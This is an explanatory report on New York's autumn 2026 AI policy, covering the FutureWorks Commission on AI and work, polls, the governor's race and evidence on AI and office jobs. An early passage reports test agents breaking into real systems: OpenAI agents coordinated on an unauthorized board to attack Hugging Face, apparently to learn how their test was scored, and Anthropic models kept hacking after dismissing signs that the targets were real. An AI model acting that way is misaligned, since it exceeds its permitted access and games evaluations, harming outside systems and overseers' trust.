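# New York's September 2026 meeting on AI policy and the measures before the state

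## Why AI was on New York's agenda in September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York held a meeting on how artificial intelligence (AI) is affecting the state (CBS News, *New York's top leaders brainstorm AI policy recommendations*, 2026). She met with the FutureWorks Commission, a 20-member panel on AI and work that was preparing recommendations for her 2027 agenda (Browne, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, 2026).

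That autumn, Hochul worried that people might lose their jobs as software took over office work, and that the most powerful AI systems might do serious harm. The commission deals with the first concern. The second is the subject of the RAISE Act, a December 2025 state law, and of much of the AI news that September.

The worry about jobs had been building since the winter. In late February Tom DiNapoli, the state comptroller, wrote to 100 companies whose shares the state pension fund holds, including Apple, Walmart and Nvidia. He asked how many jobs they had created, eliminated or restructured because of AI, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul, DiNapoli want more information on AI's threat and benefits to the workforce* (2026). On 19 August Hochul met working women from around the state at her Manhattan office. LaMantia (2026) reports in *State warns AI poses threat to office jobs mostly held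 by women* that they complained of companies using AI to screen job candidates and justify layoffs.

### Frontier models, agents and the summer's break-ins

The worry about safety involves frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single general-purpose model can write a computer program, answer a medical question or draft a lease. A model that led the field two years ago may no longer count as a frontier model. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so laws usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them.

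An AI agent is a language model with a goal and some tools. The model by itself only turns text into more text, so developers add software that runs the commands the model writes. The software returns each result to the model as new text, and the model writes another command, until the task is finished or somebody stops it. A command might search the web, edit a file or try to log in to another machine, and a person may not review any of the steps.

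Developers test their agents' hacking ability to learn what a model could do in the wrong hands. Test environments should be sealed off from real systems, but in the summer of 2026 several were not. In July, agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

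Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four break-ins by its own models. They occurred during tests whose instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic also faulted the models themselves, which had discounted evidence that the outside systems were real and recklessly continued the task. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

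Anthropic had also found and blocked attempts to misuse the models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

Spangler adds that executives of several major AI companies called for an industrywide slowdown in development early in September. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press covered the suit that month in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

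On 9 September, Hochul responded to the industry's warnings with a short statement, reproduced in WLEA's *Hochul Issues A Statement, With A Warning About A.I* (2026). She said the people who build the most powerful systems were now "sounding the alarm about potentially catastrophic risks". The Trump administration, according to her, had answered with frameworks that lacked "critical transparency, public incident reporting and accountability". She credited New York with setting a national standard for frontier models, but conceded that "states cannot solve this problem alone" and called for strong federal standards. The statement contains no new state measure and does not mention jobs.

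She was a little more specific on 21 September, at a Manhattan news conference about the new office that oversees the RAISE Act. Spangler reports her saying that the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch", a technical means of shutting an AI system down. She also called President Trump's approach to AI an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". Trump had called the worst-case scenarios a "hoax" and warned that too much regulation would help China.

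In the same weeks, the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, publicized a portal where tech workers can report dangerous or possibly illegal AI development. On 15 September Jumaane Williams, New York City's public advocate, an elected watchdog over the city's government, published a report on AI regulation, *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). It argues that states and cities are working out AI regulation on their own because there is no broad national law, and that New York City should act early because so much of the industry is settling there.

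### What voters thought of AI

The Siena Research Institute, a polling organization at Siena University near Albany, asked New Yorkers about AI in at least three surveys during 2026. It published them as *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* (2026), *Hochul Favorability & Approval Ratings Each Drop 8 Points To Lowest Levels* (2026) and *Siena Poll of Likely New York State Voters* (2026). *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes a national Fox News poll.

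| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Who answered | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siena Research Institute | 3–14 March | 810 New York residents (margin of error 3.6 points) | In all aspects of life, do AI's advantages outweigh its disadvantages, or are the disadvantages too great? | Too great 43%, advantages outweigh 37%, don't know 19% |
| Balara | Released 23 April | US voters | Does AI help or hurt each of these? | Privacy: hurts 63%, helps 13%. US job creation: 56% to 21%. National economy: 42% to 27% |
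| Siena Research Institute | 27–30 April | 806 registered New York voters (4.2 points) | Is the US on the right track or headed in the wrong direction on addressing how AI is becoming part of daily lives? | Wrong direction 58%, right track 24% |
| Siena Research Institute | 3–6 August | 811 likely New York voters (4.2 points; 4.6 for the 691 who finished the survey) | Is your view of AI favorable or unfavorable? | Unfavorable 52%, favorable 29% |

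Opinion leans against AI in every row, but the margin depends a good deal on the question's wording. The March and August figures do not show that AI's reputation fell over those five months, because people were asked in March to weigh good against bad and in August only for a general impression. The polls also covered different groups, one surveying likely voters and the other residents.

The March survey also found that two-thirds of New Yorkers used AI chatbots, and that 44% of all New Yorkers did so at least weekly. Among weekly users, 26% thought AI's disadvantages too great, compared with 63% of people who had never used a chatbot. People under 50 were about as likely as older people to think the disadvantages too great (42% and 43%), even though far more of them were weekly users (58% and 26%). So at least some younger New Yorkers must be warier of AI than older people who use it about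 as much.

The April question covered only how the country is handling AI, so in New York the answers partly reflect opinions of President Trump, whom 64% of voters in the same poll viewed unfavorably. Democrats said the country was headed in the wrong direction on AI by 69% to 18%. Republicans split almost evenly, with 38% saying right track and 36% wrong direction, although they thought the country was on the right track on five of the other six issues in the survey.

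The New York surveys contain little about jobs, the commission's subject. The table's only figures on jobs come from Fox News, which found voters pessimistic about job creation and more so about privacy.

The Siena Research Institute tested one state measure directly in its August poll. In July Hochul had signed an executive order for a one-year moratorium on new large data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. Voters called it the right decision by 52% to 25%, and Republicans agreed by 40% to 27%. Such support across party lines is unusual for a Democratic governor's decision three months before an election.

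### The governor's race

The commission met five weeks before election day, while Hochul was running for re-election. She had become governor in 2021, when Andrew Cuomo resigned, and won a full term the next year. Her Republican opponent was Bruce Blakeman, the executive of Nassau County on Long Island, who had Trump's backing.

Hochul's lead over Blakeman had shrunk from 26 points in January (54% to 28%) to 20 in June (52% to 32%) and 10 in August (49% to 39%). Part of the August drop may be due to Siena's switch that month from polling registered voters to polling likely ones. Siena Research Institute (2026) questioned 1,144 likely voters between 11 and 17 September and found Hochul ahead by 50% to 41%, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. She led by 34 points in New York City and by two in its suburbs, but trailed by three upstate. In August 2022 she had led that year's opponent, Lee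 Zeldin, by 14 points, and she went on to win by six.

Hochul made AI part of her campaign mainly through the data-center moratorium, which she "heavily promoted", according to City & State (2026), a magazine on New York politics. That September she also accused Washington of neglecting the dangers of frontier models. AI was not among Blakeman's main issues, which The Yeshiva World's *Kathy Hochul Wins Reelection, Defeating Republican Bruce Blakeman* (2026) lists as crime, taxes, affordability and immigration.

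Hochul won on 3 November. The Associated Press called the race at 9 p.m., the minute the polls closed (*Democrat Kathy Hochul wins reelection for governor in New York*, 2026), and *Kathy Hochul re-elected New York governor, defeats Bruce Blakeman* (Campbell, Wuthmann and Kim, 2026) describes an easy victory. AI probably had little to do with it. When Siena asked in August which candidate would do better on five issues, AI was not among them. The five were housing, prices, energy, safety and immigration.

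The election result settled who would receive the commission's recommendations. A week after the election, Hochul continued making AI policy by setting up a state center to study whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026).

### How a recommendation becomes policy

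A commission's recommendations are not binding, and some commissions never make any. According to Route Fifty, Hochul launched a Commission on the Future of Health Care in 2023, with a report due by the end of 2024, but the report was still not out in March 2026. She promised that FutureWorks would be different, with proposals the state could carry out "either by executive order, by policy, or in our next budget". She did not mention ordinary bills, which is how the RAISE Act came about.

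Governors usually announce such proposals in the State of the State, their address to the legislature each January. The speech has no legal force, but it shows legislators, agencies and lobbyists what the governor will push for that year. LaMantia reports that the commission aimed to finish by the fall so that Hochul could draw on its work in January 2027. LaMantia also reports that Hochul expected her proposals to cover training, both in using AI and for work that AI is less likely to replace, such as healthcare. Wilson (2026), in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, reports that by late November Hochul was also promising to make AI regulation a key topic of the address.

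Promises made in the governor's addresses can take time to carry out. In her 2025 address, Hochul pledged to train state employees in the use of AI. On 6 April 2026, she announced that the state was extending that training to its entire workforce of more than 100,000 people, according to NYPPL's *Artificial Intelligence education and training now available to New York State's workforce* (2026), a post on a blog about public employment law.

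An executive order is the quickest of the four routes because it takes effect once the governor signs it, as the data-center moratorium did in July. But she can use only powers that the constitution or existing statutes give her. An order cannot appropriate money, and the next governor can revoke it.

A state agency can also make a rule if a statute gives it authority over the subject. The agency first publishes a proposal in the State Register, the state's official weekly bulletin. It then takes public comments for at least 60 days before adopting the rule, revising it or dropping it. Once in force, the rule binds businesses and the public much as a statute does. An agency can mostly skip this procedure for internal practices, such as staff training.

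Anything that costs a lot of money has to go through the budget. The governor normally submits a budget in January, but the deadline is 1 February in the year after an election for governor, as in 2027. The constitution puts her in a strong bargaining position, because legislators may remove or reduce her spending items and add separate ones of their own, but may not rewrite hers. Governors therefore like to put policy into budget bills, and negotiations often run past the start of the fiscal year on 1 April. In 2026 the budget, of more than $260 billion, was still late at the end of April. Hochul and the legislature agreed on an earlier AI project, Empire AI, in the budget for fiscal year 2025. It is a research consortium with a computing center at the University at Buffalo and $275 million of state money, according to Caribbean Life's *Hochul seeks to make NY a global leader in artificial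 intelligence*.

The remaining route is a bill. The Assembly and the Senate must pass the same text, and most of the year's bills pass shortly before the session winds down in June. Once the legislature delivers a bill to the governor, she has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, or thirty days if the legislature has finally adjourned. By custom, the legislature spreads these deliveries over the rest of the year. In the meantime, the governor's lawyers ask for changes and the sponsors accept some of them. She then signs the original bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass the agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, early in the next session. A bill passed in June may therefore become law in December and not reach its final form until the following spring.

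Several AI bills were in that waiting period when the commission met. One would make employers report how AI affects their hiring and their workforce. It had passed in June, and by early September lawmakers were publicly urging Hochul to act on it, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026), a report on the news site FingerLakes1.com. On 13 October State Senator Kristen Gonzalez was still asking Hochul to sign bills about chatbots and data centers, in *New York still needs more AI regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026). She had to make that case in public because legislators have few other ways to put pressure on the governor. They can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house, but they last did so in 2006, according to the magazine that carried Wilson's article.

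## The FutureWorks Commission and its 29 September meeting

Hochul announced the FutureWorks Commission on 19 March 2026 at a breakfast of the Association for a Better New York, a civic group with close ties to business. According to City & State, she said its members would be AI experts, people from the technology industry, workers' advocates and business leaders. She told the audience that if AI was going to remake the global economy, "New York must be on the front lines". Hoodline's *Hochul’s AI War Room* (2026) also quotes her warning that "almost no line of work is immune".

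The commission had no members until Monday, 18 May, when Hochul named them and said preparing the economy for AI might be "the defining challenge of our time", according to Billionaires.Africa's *Fortune 500 CEO Thasunda Brown Duckett co-chairs New York's new AI workforce* (2026). Because she launched the panel in two steps, some accounts date it from March and others from May. Allwork.Space's *New York Zeroes In On Workers Most Vulnerable To AI Job Disruption* (2026), a reprinted USA TODAY Network story, gives May.

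The members expected to meet for the first time in late July, according to *Cornell labor expert tapped for New York commission on AI and workforce* (2026), a report on FingerLakes1.com. That was four months after the announcement and left them about five months to finish by the end of the year.

### What the commission is supposed to do

Hochul's office described the commission's job in a 6 April release, which NYPPL reprinted. The commission is to recommend measures that "protect the economic security of workers while harnessing the economic benefits of AI" and find "real-time data strategies" for monitoring AI's impact. Hochul's office also mentioned steps by companies and government, and said workers, families and small businesses should gain from AI, "not just large corporations".

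The data may be the harder half of the job. The official unemployment rate shows how many people are looking for work, but not whether software replaced them. LaMantia reports that Molly Kinder, one of the commission's three co-chairs, said in August that a factory closes all at once, but employers may cut office jobs one or two at a time. Cuts that small do not trigger the notices that larger employers must file before a mass layoff, so New York could lose many office jobs before its own records showed it.

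The companies have much of the missing information, and an advisory panel cannot make them hand it over. Voluntary requests can be slow. About a month after the state comptroller wrote to 100 companies, his office had started to receive some responses, according to City & State. Several companies, including Visa, Morgan Stanley, IBM and Verizon, had asked for meetings to discuss his concerns. The comptroller had more leverage than the commission has, because he was writing for a pension fund that owns shares in all of them.

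The commission also cannot change a law, write a regulation or spend state money, but it can recommend that others do so. Hoodline, citing a report by the television channel NY1, lists changes to state law and regulations among the possible recommendations, which would allow the commission to propose ordinary bills too.

### Who sits on it

Co-chair Tom Perez was US secretary of labor under President Obama and later led the Democratic National Committee. Thasunda Brown Duckett, another co-chair, is chief executive of TIAA, which manages retirement savings for teachers, researchers, health workers and others. It manages about $1.3 trillion for more than five million clients, Billionaires.Africa reports. She previously ran JPMorgan Chase's consumer bank, a business with 50,000 employees. Financial companies employ many people in the clerical and customer-service work that AI may take over,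 so Duckett knows the problem as an employer.

When Hochul appointed her, Kinder was leading a multiyear project on AI and work at the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. By August she had left Brookings and founded the Breakwater Initiative.

Alexander Colvin, dean of Cornell University's School of Industrial and Labor Relations, is also a member. Researchers at the school study where employers are using AI and how businesses and workers can adapt.

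Hochul's office describes the 20 members as experts in technology, workforce development, education and the economy, and the report on Colvin's appointment also mentions labor. Together, Perez, Duckett, Kinder and Colvin know a great deal about labor markets and large employers. Although Perez and Colvin have spent much of their careers on labor questions, none of the four leads a union, runs a small business or works for an AI developer. Representatives of those groups would have to come from the other 16 members. Small businesses have a particular claim to representation because the mandate names them.

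Colvin and Kinder also seem to expect different things from AI. Colvin compares it to the industrial revolution, which moved work from farms to factories. Jobs "won't necessarily go away, but they will shift", he said when he was appointed. Kinder agrees that AI could free people for other, perhaps better-paid, tasks, but in August she called displacement "the scenario that I'm most focused on". She worries that many women in office jobs have little to fall back on if the change is fast. Colvin's comparison offers little reassurance about a fast change, because the move from farms to factories took generations.

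The disagreement affects what the commission should recommend. If jobs mostly shift, the state can concentrate on training people for the new ones, but if many disappear quickly, training will come too late for some workers, who will need income in the meantime. Hochul's August preview emphasized AI skills and fields such as healthcare, which was closer to Colvin's view.

### The worker roundtables

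Hochul has also been meeting workers directly. The first session was with New Yorkers who had lost technology jobs to AI. She said on 19 August that it had taken place "a few months ago", so it may have come before the commission's first meeting. The second session, held on 19 August, was with women whose jobs AI was changing or might change. News 12's *Gov. Hochul launches feedback sessions for workers impacted by AI* (2026) confirms that two sessions had taken place by 21 August.

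The workers' comments are supposed to help shape the commission's recommendations, according to Allwork.Space. Kinder, one of the co-chairs, heard them in person at the August session.

Petra Cruz, an administrative assistant at the Dominican Women's Development Center in Manhattan, told Hochul that a victim of domestic violence might come into her office screaming and crying, and that a robot could not hold that person's hand. Lynn Brooks made much the same argument. She helps customers of the health insurer Highmark with their benefits and claims, and some of them call just after a cancer diagnosis. Her union, OPEIU Local 153, tells her story in *Local 153 Executive Board Member, Lynn Brooks, meets with Governor Kathy Hochul* (2026).

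Both accounts show that a clerical worker may spend part of the day comforting people, even if the job title does not suggest it. The job could still be cut, because an employer could give the paperwork to AI and keep a smaller staff for the difficult calls. Those workers would then have harder days.

The roundtables are useful for finding problems. A count of layoffs, for example, would miss the complaint about AI screening job applicants. But two small groups cannot show how common these experiences are, and the governor's office presumably chose whom to invite. The August session was also a public event in an election year, with a press conference alongside the participants.

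### The meeting on 29 September

At the September meeting, Hochul met with her commission, a panel of experts she had appointed. She was the only participant with the power to turn an idea into policy, though CBS News covered the meeting under a headline about New York's "top leaders" brainstorming AI policy.

CBS News gives the date, a Tuesday, and Browne, reporting three days later for the public radio station WAMC, identifies the commission. The two reports almost certainly describe the same meeting, since in both Hochul discusses AI's effects on the state while recommendations were being prepared. WAMC's summary calls the group the "FutureMeet Commission", evidently by mistake, because its photo caption gives the correct name.

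CBS News describes the subject as AI's impact on the state, which could include anything from data centers to dangerous models. Browne describes it as the impact on the workforce, which fits the commission's mandate better. According to the photo caption, which reads like a press release, the recommendations are meant "to shape policies that protect workers across New York". Hochul had talked about shutting down dangerous AI systems eight days earlier, but at an event for a different state office.

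It is unclear how many of the 20 members attended or which ideas they put to Hochul. The word "brainstorm" suggests they had not settled on a list. If the commission started in late July, it had been working for about two months and had three left.

The end of September was a sensible time for the governor to hear from the commission's members. State agencies usually submit their spending requests in the fall, while her staff work on the January address and the budget. Staff could still estimate the cost of an idea raised on 29 September and include it in the address and the budget, but they would have only a few weeks to do so for an idea that first appeared in a report at the end of December.

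### When the recommendations are due

Accounts of the report's deadline differ. On the day of the announcement, City & State wrote that Hochul had not set one. Hoodline, again relying on NY1, reported the next day that she wanted the report by the end of 2026, in time for the following year's budget talks. Hoodline labels its article AI-assisted, so it would be weak evidence on its own. In August, LaMantia said the target was "by the fall".

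The governor's office said that month that the commission would deliver its recommendations by the end of the year so that New York could "pursue new measures in the coming year", according to Allwork.Space. LaMantia's reference to fall may reflect an earlier internal target, or just loose wording, since fall lasts until late December. The commission does not appear to have published its recommendations by early December, but the deadline had not yet passed.

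In October, Hochul announced a training hub in Queens for careers in AI (Scalia, 2026, *Hochul announces AI-focused training hub in Queens*). She chose training as part of her response to AI's effects on work without waiting for the commission's recommendations, though the commission may still advise on who should use such a hub and what it should teach.

Hochul made her clearest statement about the next State of the State on 24 November, when she signed a law banning the sale of toys with AI chatbots for five years and said AI regulation would be a key topic of the address, Wilson reports. That is good evidence that the January address will cover AI, but much weaker evidence that it will cover the commission's work, because she was speaking about regulation at the signing of a law on children's toys. Training office workers and restricting chatbots need different laws and funding, and Hochul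 could do a lot of one and very little of the other.

### What business and labor want from it

Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in the city, welcomed the commission on the day Hochul announced it. Its president, Julie Samuels, said the group was encouraged by an effort to bring government, business, researchers and labor together, according to Tech:NYC (2026). She also praised the state's spending on education, training and help for small businesses. In particular, she welcomed the choice of Welcome to Chinatown, which had been through one of Tech:NYC's own programs, as a statewide hub for AI assistance. The industry risked little by endorsing the commission, because in March it had no members or proposals, and any recommendations it later made would not bind companies.

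Speaking for labor, Brooks told Hochul that the state should pass legislation on how employers introduce AI and make them negotiate with unions about its effects. OPEIU Local 153 quotes Brooks as saying that AI has some benefits, provided it remains a tool to assist workers and does not replace them.

The commission could recommend a duty to bargain, but New York may not be able to impose one widely. Federal law governs collective bargaining at most private companies and generally prevents states from adding their own rules. The state has more freedom with its own employees. It could also require private companies to give workers notice or information about AI, a weaker protection than a right to negotiate.

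Other labor leaders want Hochul to sign the AI Labor Information Act, a June bill that has already passed the legislature and would make employers report how AI is affecting their workforce. They called for her signature in late August at an event in Rochester with State Senator Michelle Hinchey and Harry Bronson, who chairs the Assembly's labor committee, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

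### Is the commission a way to postpone decisions?

The timing gives that suspicion some support. Hochul announced the commission in March and set its deadline for the end of December, so she did not have to accept or reject any recommendations before facing voters in November. She could tell workers that the state was planning help while assuring employers that it had decided nothing.

She did act on AI in other ways during those months, halting new large data centers in July, announcing the Queens hub in October and signing the toy law in November. None of these measures places a duty on employers that replace workers with AI. A commission on AI and work makes the decision whether to impose such a duty the easiest kind to put off.

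The AI Labor Information Act is therefore a better test than whether the commission is on time. Hochul could reasonably wait to sign it, because the commission is supposed to work out what data the state needs and might prefer to ask employers different questions. But she can negotiate changes to the bill before signing it, and the state could use both the bill's yearly reports and the real-time data the commission is looking for. A new law would also need time to produce its first reports, so waiting would leave New York with less information in the meantime about which jobs were disappearing.

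Hochul answers the objection by saying that her commission will produce proposals she can carry out. Her record includes one precedent that supports this claim and one that weakens it. When she announced FutureWorks, the public had seen only a newspaper's preview of some possible recommendations from her overdue health care commission.

Hochul asked her Emerging Technology Advisory Board for a plan to develop the state's technology industry. The board's co-chairs were Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, and Tarika Barrett, who heads Girls Who Code, a nonprofit that teaches programming. After about six months' work, the board published recommendations on AI and estimated that generative AI could expand New York's economy by up to $100 billion through higher productivity (Emerging Technology Advisory Board, 2024).

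Several programs in Hochul's January 2025 address followed the board's recommendations, according to the April release that NYPPL reprinted. They included AI training for students, money for startups and help for small businesses that wanted to use AI. Hochul also pledged in that address to train state employees. That training began in the fall of 2025 with a pilot for more than 1,200 people in eight agencies and opened to the other state employees in April 2026. An advisory board's recommendations can therefore reach the governor's address quickly, but the resulting programs may take another year or more to reach most of the people they are for.

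The FutureWorks timetable resembles the technology board's, with a report due shortly before a January address. Its subject is more difficult because employers and unions are likely to disagree about who should pay when AI eliminates a job, whereas few people object to training or to money for startups. Another of the 2025 programs was supposed to track the effects of new technologies on the workforce, but little more than a year later Hochul was asking a new commission how to monitor AI's impact on jobs.

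## What is known about AI and jobs in New York

Hochul's August roundtable was for women in office and administrative jobs, such as executive assistants, bookkeepers and customer service representatives. Women hold about 84% of these jobs in New York. About 169,000 people on Long Island do this work, which makes up 13% of all jobs there, LaMantia reports. The statewide total is about 1.16 million and the median wage is $51,771, according to Concourse's *Office and Administrative Support Occupations*, a page on an unofficial website that uses state data.

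Much office work consists of handling text and records, which language models do well, so office jobs are a sensible place to look for signs that AI is replacing workers in New York. Several studies have found that employers are hiring fewer young people in the occupations AI affects most, but there is little evidence yet that employers are dismissing experienced workers.

### How researchers measure exposure

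Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually start from O*NET, a federal database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published the best-known measure in *Science* in 2024. They had people and a language model rate each task. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do that, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is roughly the average of its tasks' scores.

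A New York office clerk is a convenient example because Concourse's prototype career guide, *Office Clerks, General*, sorts ten of the job's main tasks in much the same way.

| Rating | Tasks | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could do much of it alone | Sending out bills and invoices; updating files and databases; sorting and filing records | 1 | 3 |
| AI could help, with extra software | Answering the telephone; handling questions, orders and complaints | 0.5 | 1 |
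| AI is unlikely to speed it up | Operating office machines; handling money and basic bookkeeping; running errands; training other staff; counting and measuring materials | 0 | 0 |

The ten tasks score four points in total, so the clerk's exposure is 40%. It would be 30% if the two tasks that need extra software scored zero, and 50% if they scored one point each. The result therefore depends partly on how much of that software employers already have.

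These ten tasks are only a selection. For the whole job, Concourse gives two figures, "about half" and "about 75%". These would be consistent if the higher figure counts every task AI could help with and the lower one gives half weight to tasks that need extra software. In that case, AI could do about a quarter of a clerk's tasks alone and about another half with extra software.

The ratings also go out of date. The guide lists operating personal computers among the tasks AI is unlikely to speed up, but AI agents now operate computers. Outdated ratings matter less when researchers use exposure to rank occupations, as most do, than when someone cites 40% as a fact about clerks.

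Another way to measure jobs' exposure to AI is to count what people already use it for. This method puts programmers near the top because they adopted AI first. Economists at Northwestern University recently recalculated exposure to reflect the whole workforce instead of just current AI users, and secretaries and routine clerks rose to the top, according to *Forget coders. The real AI threat is in the back office* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

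### From exposure to displacement

Suppose an office has ten clerks who each work 40 hours a week, 400 hours in all. Exposed tasks take up 40% of their time, and AI halves the time those tasks need. The same work then takes 320 hours, which eight clerks can do.

If the amount of work stays the same, the employer can cut two jobs. If faster or cheaper service brings in 25% more work, the office needs 400 hours again and keeps all ten jobs. The employer could also keep everyone and give them other duties. Exposure is 40% in each case, so it can't be used to predict which will happen. The outcome depends on how much more work customers want and how the employer uses the time saved.

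AI's effect on jobs also depends on the size of the office. If AI saves a fifth of an assistant's time, an office with only one assistant still needs her, and she may just get more done. A company with 500 clerks could stop replacing the ones who leave. Athreya (2026), research director of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, writes in *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring* that a job is a bundle of tasks, and when AI takes over some of them, people can spend more time on the others. But he warns that specialized workers are vulnerable if the one skill they sell suddenly loses its value.

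Earlier office technology eliminated some jobs and improved others. US businesses employ far fewer secretaries than they did 50 years ago, but the remaining jobs are more complex and better paid, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. When secretarial work disappeared in the 1980s and 1990s, many women responded by going to college. Those who didn't often ended up in physically demanding, poorly paid jobs in retail, hospitality and healthcare. The benefits of higher productivity went mostly to other people.

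### What the state projects

New York's Labor Department expects office and administrative work to shrink. LaMantia describes the projection as a decline of 7,100 job openings a year through 2034, or 0.6% annually, but the figure almost certainly refers to total jobs rather than openings. 7,100 is 0.6% of about 1.18 million, which is close to the total number of office workers in the state. It would be more than 4% of the 160,321 annual openings that Concourse gives.

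Labor economists distinguish projected growth from job openings. Projected growth is the change in total employment, while openings also include the vacancies left by people who retire or change occupations, as O*NET explains. Employers can therefore hire many people into a shrinking occupation. For example, one federal category of miscellaneous office workers had 232,900 employees in 2024 and was projected to shrink, but O*NET's *Office and Administrative Support Workers, All Other* lists 21,300 openings a year.

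The projection therefore probably means that New York will lose about 7,100 office jobs a year, or some 71,000 over the decade, about 6% of the total. Employers could cut that many jobs without laying anyone off by leaving roughly one vacancy in twenty unfilled. People looking for office work would then have fewer openings to apply for.

The 71,000 losses are not all due to AI, and the state's total does not separate AI's effect from that of older software. Emily Rolen, an economist at the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, told Fortune (2026) that technology had been limiting demand for office workers through several rounds of projections. Word processing, speech-to-text transcription and scheduling software all contributed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) now expects AI to dampen demand for administrative support as well.

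The outlook seems to have worsened a lot from one round of projections to the next. Concourse still shows office employment in New York growing by 9.6% by 2032, a figure that apparently comes from an earlier round. Some of that projected growth may have been recovery from the pandemic.

The change of rounds also affects the comparison with Long Island, where the Labor Department expected office work to grow by 0.3% a year through 2032. LaMantia calls this a brighter picture than the statewide decline through 2034. But if the Long Island figure comes from the earlier round, it should be compared with statewide growth of 9.6%, or about 0.9% a year, which would make Long Island's outlook weaker than the state's.

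### Kinder's worry and Kent's answer

Kinder expects office jobs to disappear one or two at a time, and she worries about what will happen to the women who lose them. These are middle-class jobs, she said in August, and the women in them "have fewer cushions if change comes really fast". She told The New York Times that AI could do to women without college degrees what deindustrialization did to men without them. Many would find another job, but it might be much worse.

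There is good evidence that clerical workers are less able to adapt to losing their jobs. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, scored 356 occupations on workers' savings, age, skill transferability and local population density, then compared the scores with the occupations' exposure to AI. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million were in jobs with above-average capacity to adapt, including software developers, lawyers and financial managers.

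Another 6.1 million workers were in both the most exposed quarter and the quarter least able to adapt. About 86% of them were women. The largest occupation in this group was office clerks, with 2.5 million workers, followed by secretaries and administrative assistants, with 1.7 million. Older workers have particular trouble finding new work. Manning and colleagues cite research on people who lost jobs in the Great Recession, which found that those aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work afterward than those aged 35 to 44.

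The index favors large cities because displaced workers there have more employers to choose from. A clerk in Manhattan should therefore recover more easily than one in a small upstate city. Office workers upstate also earn less (the median is $45,673 in the North Country and $56,838 in New York City), so many probably have less saved.

Kinder's two arguments are not fully consistent. If companies cut jobs one or two at a time, a clerk who loses hers can still apply for similar work at other companies. Manning and colleagues say their index works best in that situation, because it is based mostly on studies of local job losses. If thousands of clerks lost their jobs at once, the state would notice more easily, but each worker would be harmed more, because similar jobs would be scarce and even substantial savings might run out.

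Steven Kent, an economist at Molloy University on Long Island, is more optimistic. He told Newsday that the island's jobs are concentrated in healthcare, education and tourism, which AI cannot easily automate. He also expects productivity gains to create new business, which would mean more work for administrative staff because "customers want to speak to people".

His second point is the case in which the office with ten clerks gets 25% more work. That could happen, but he does not estimate how much new business there would be. His first point is about industries, but the threat is to particular occupations within them. A hospital cannot automate most nursing, but it also employs billing clerks, medical secretaries and receptionists. Many of Long Island's 169,000 office workers could therefore do badly even if its economy did well.

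Employment data do give Kent some support. In the payroll records described below, the gap between young workers more exposed to AI and those less exposed was much smaller in education, health and public administration than in finance, information and professional services. Hospitals and schools may be slower to replace office staff, or they may be growing fast enough to still need them.

### What payroll records show

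The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

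Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still grew by about 4%.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed groups had grown as fast as the others, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 they had in November 2022. They had 89, a shortfall of 19%. By the same calculation, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so the gap has been widening. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

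The shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations. Since 2022, young workers in these occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, as have young workers elsewhere. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which reviews the literature, cites another study that compared junior and senior staff within companies that had adopted AI. That study found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment, mainly through slower hiring.

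Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use AI, using Anthropic's data on whether users of its Claude models hand over a task entirely or work on it with the model. Employment among young workers fell most in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, and was flat or rising where they mostly worked with the model.

In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a college degree, the gap extended to workers up to age 30, so experience may protect office clerks less than it protects lawyers or engineers. The averages also fell more steeply for young women than for young men, partly because women are more concentrated in exposed occupations.

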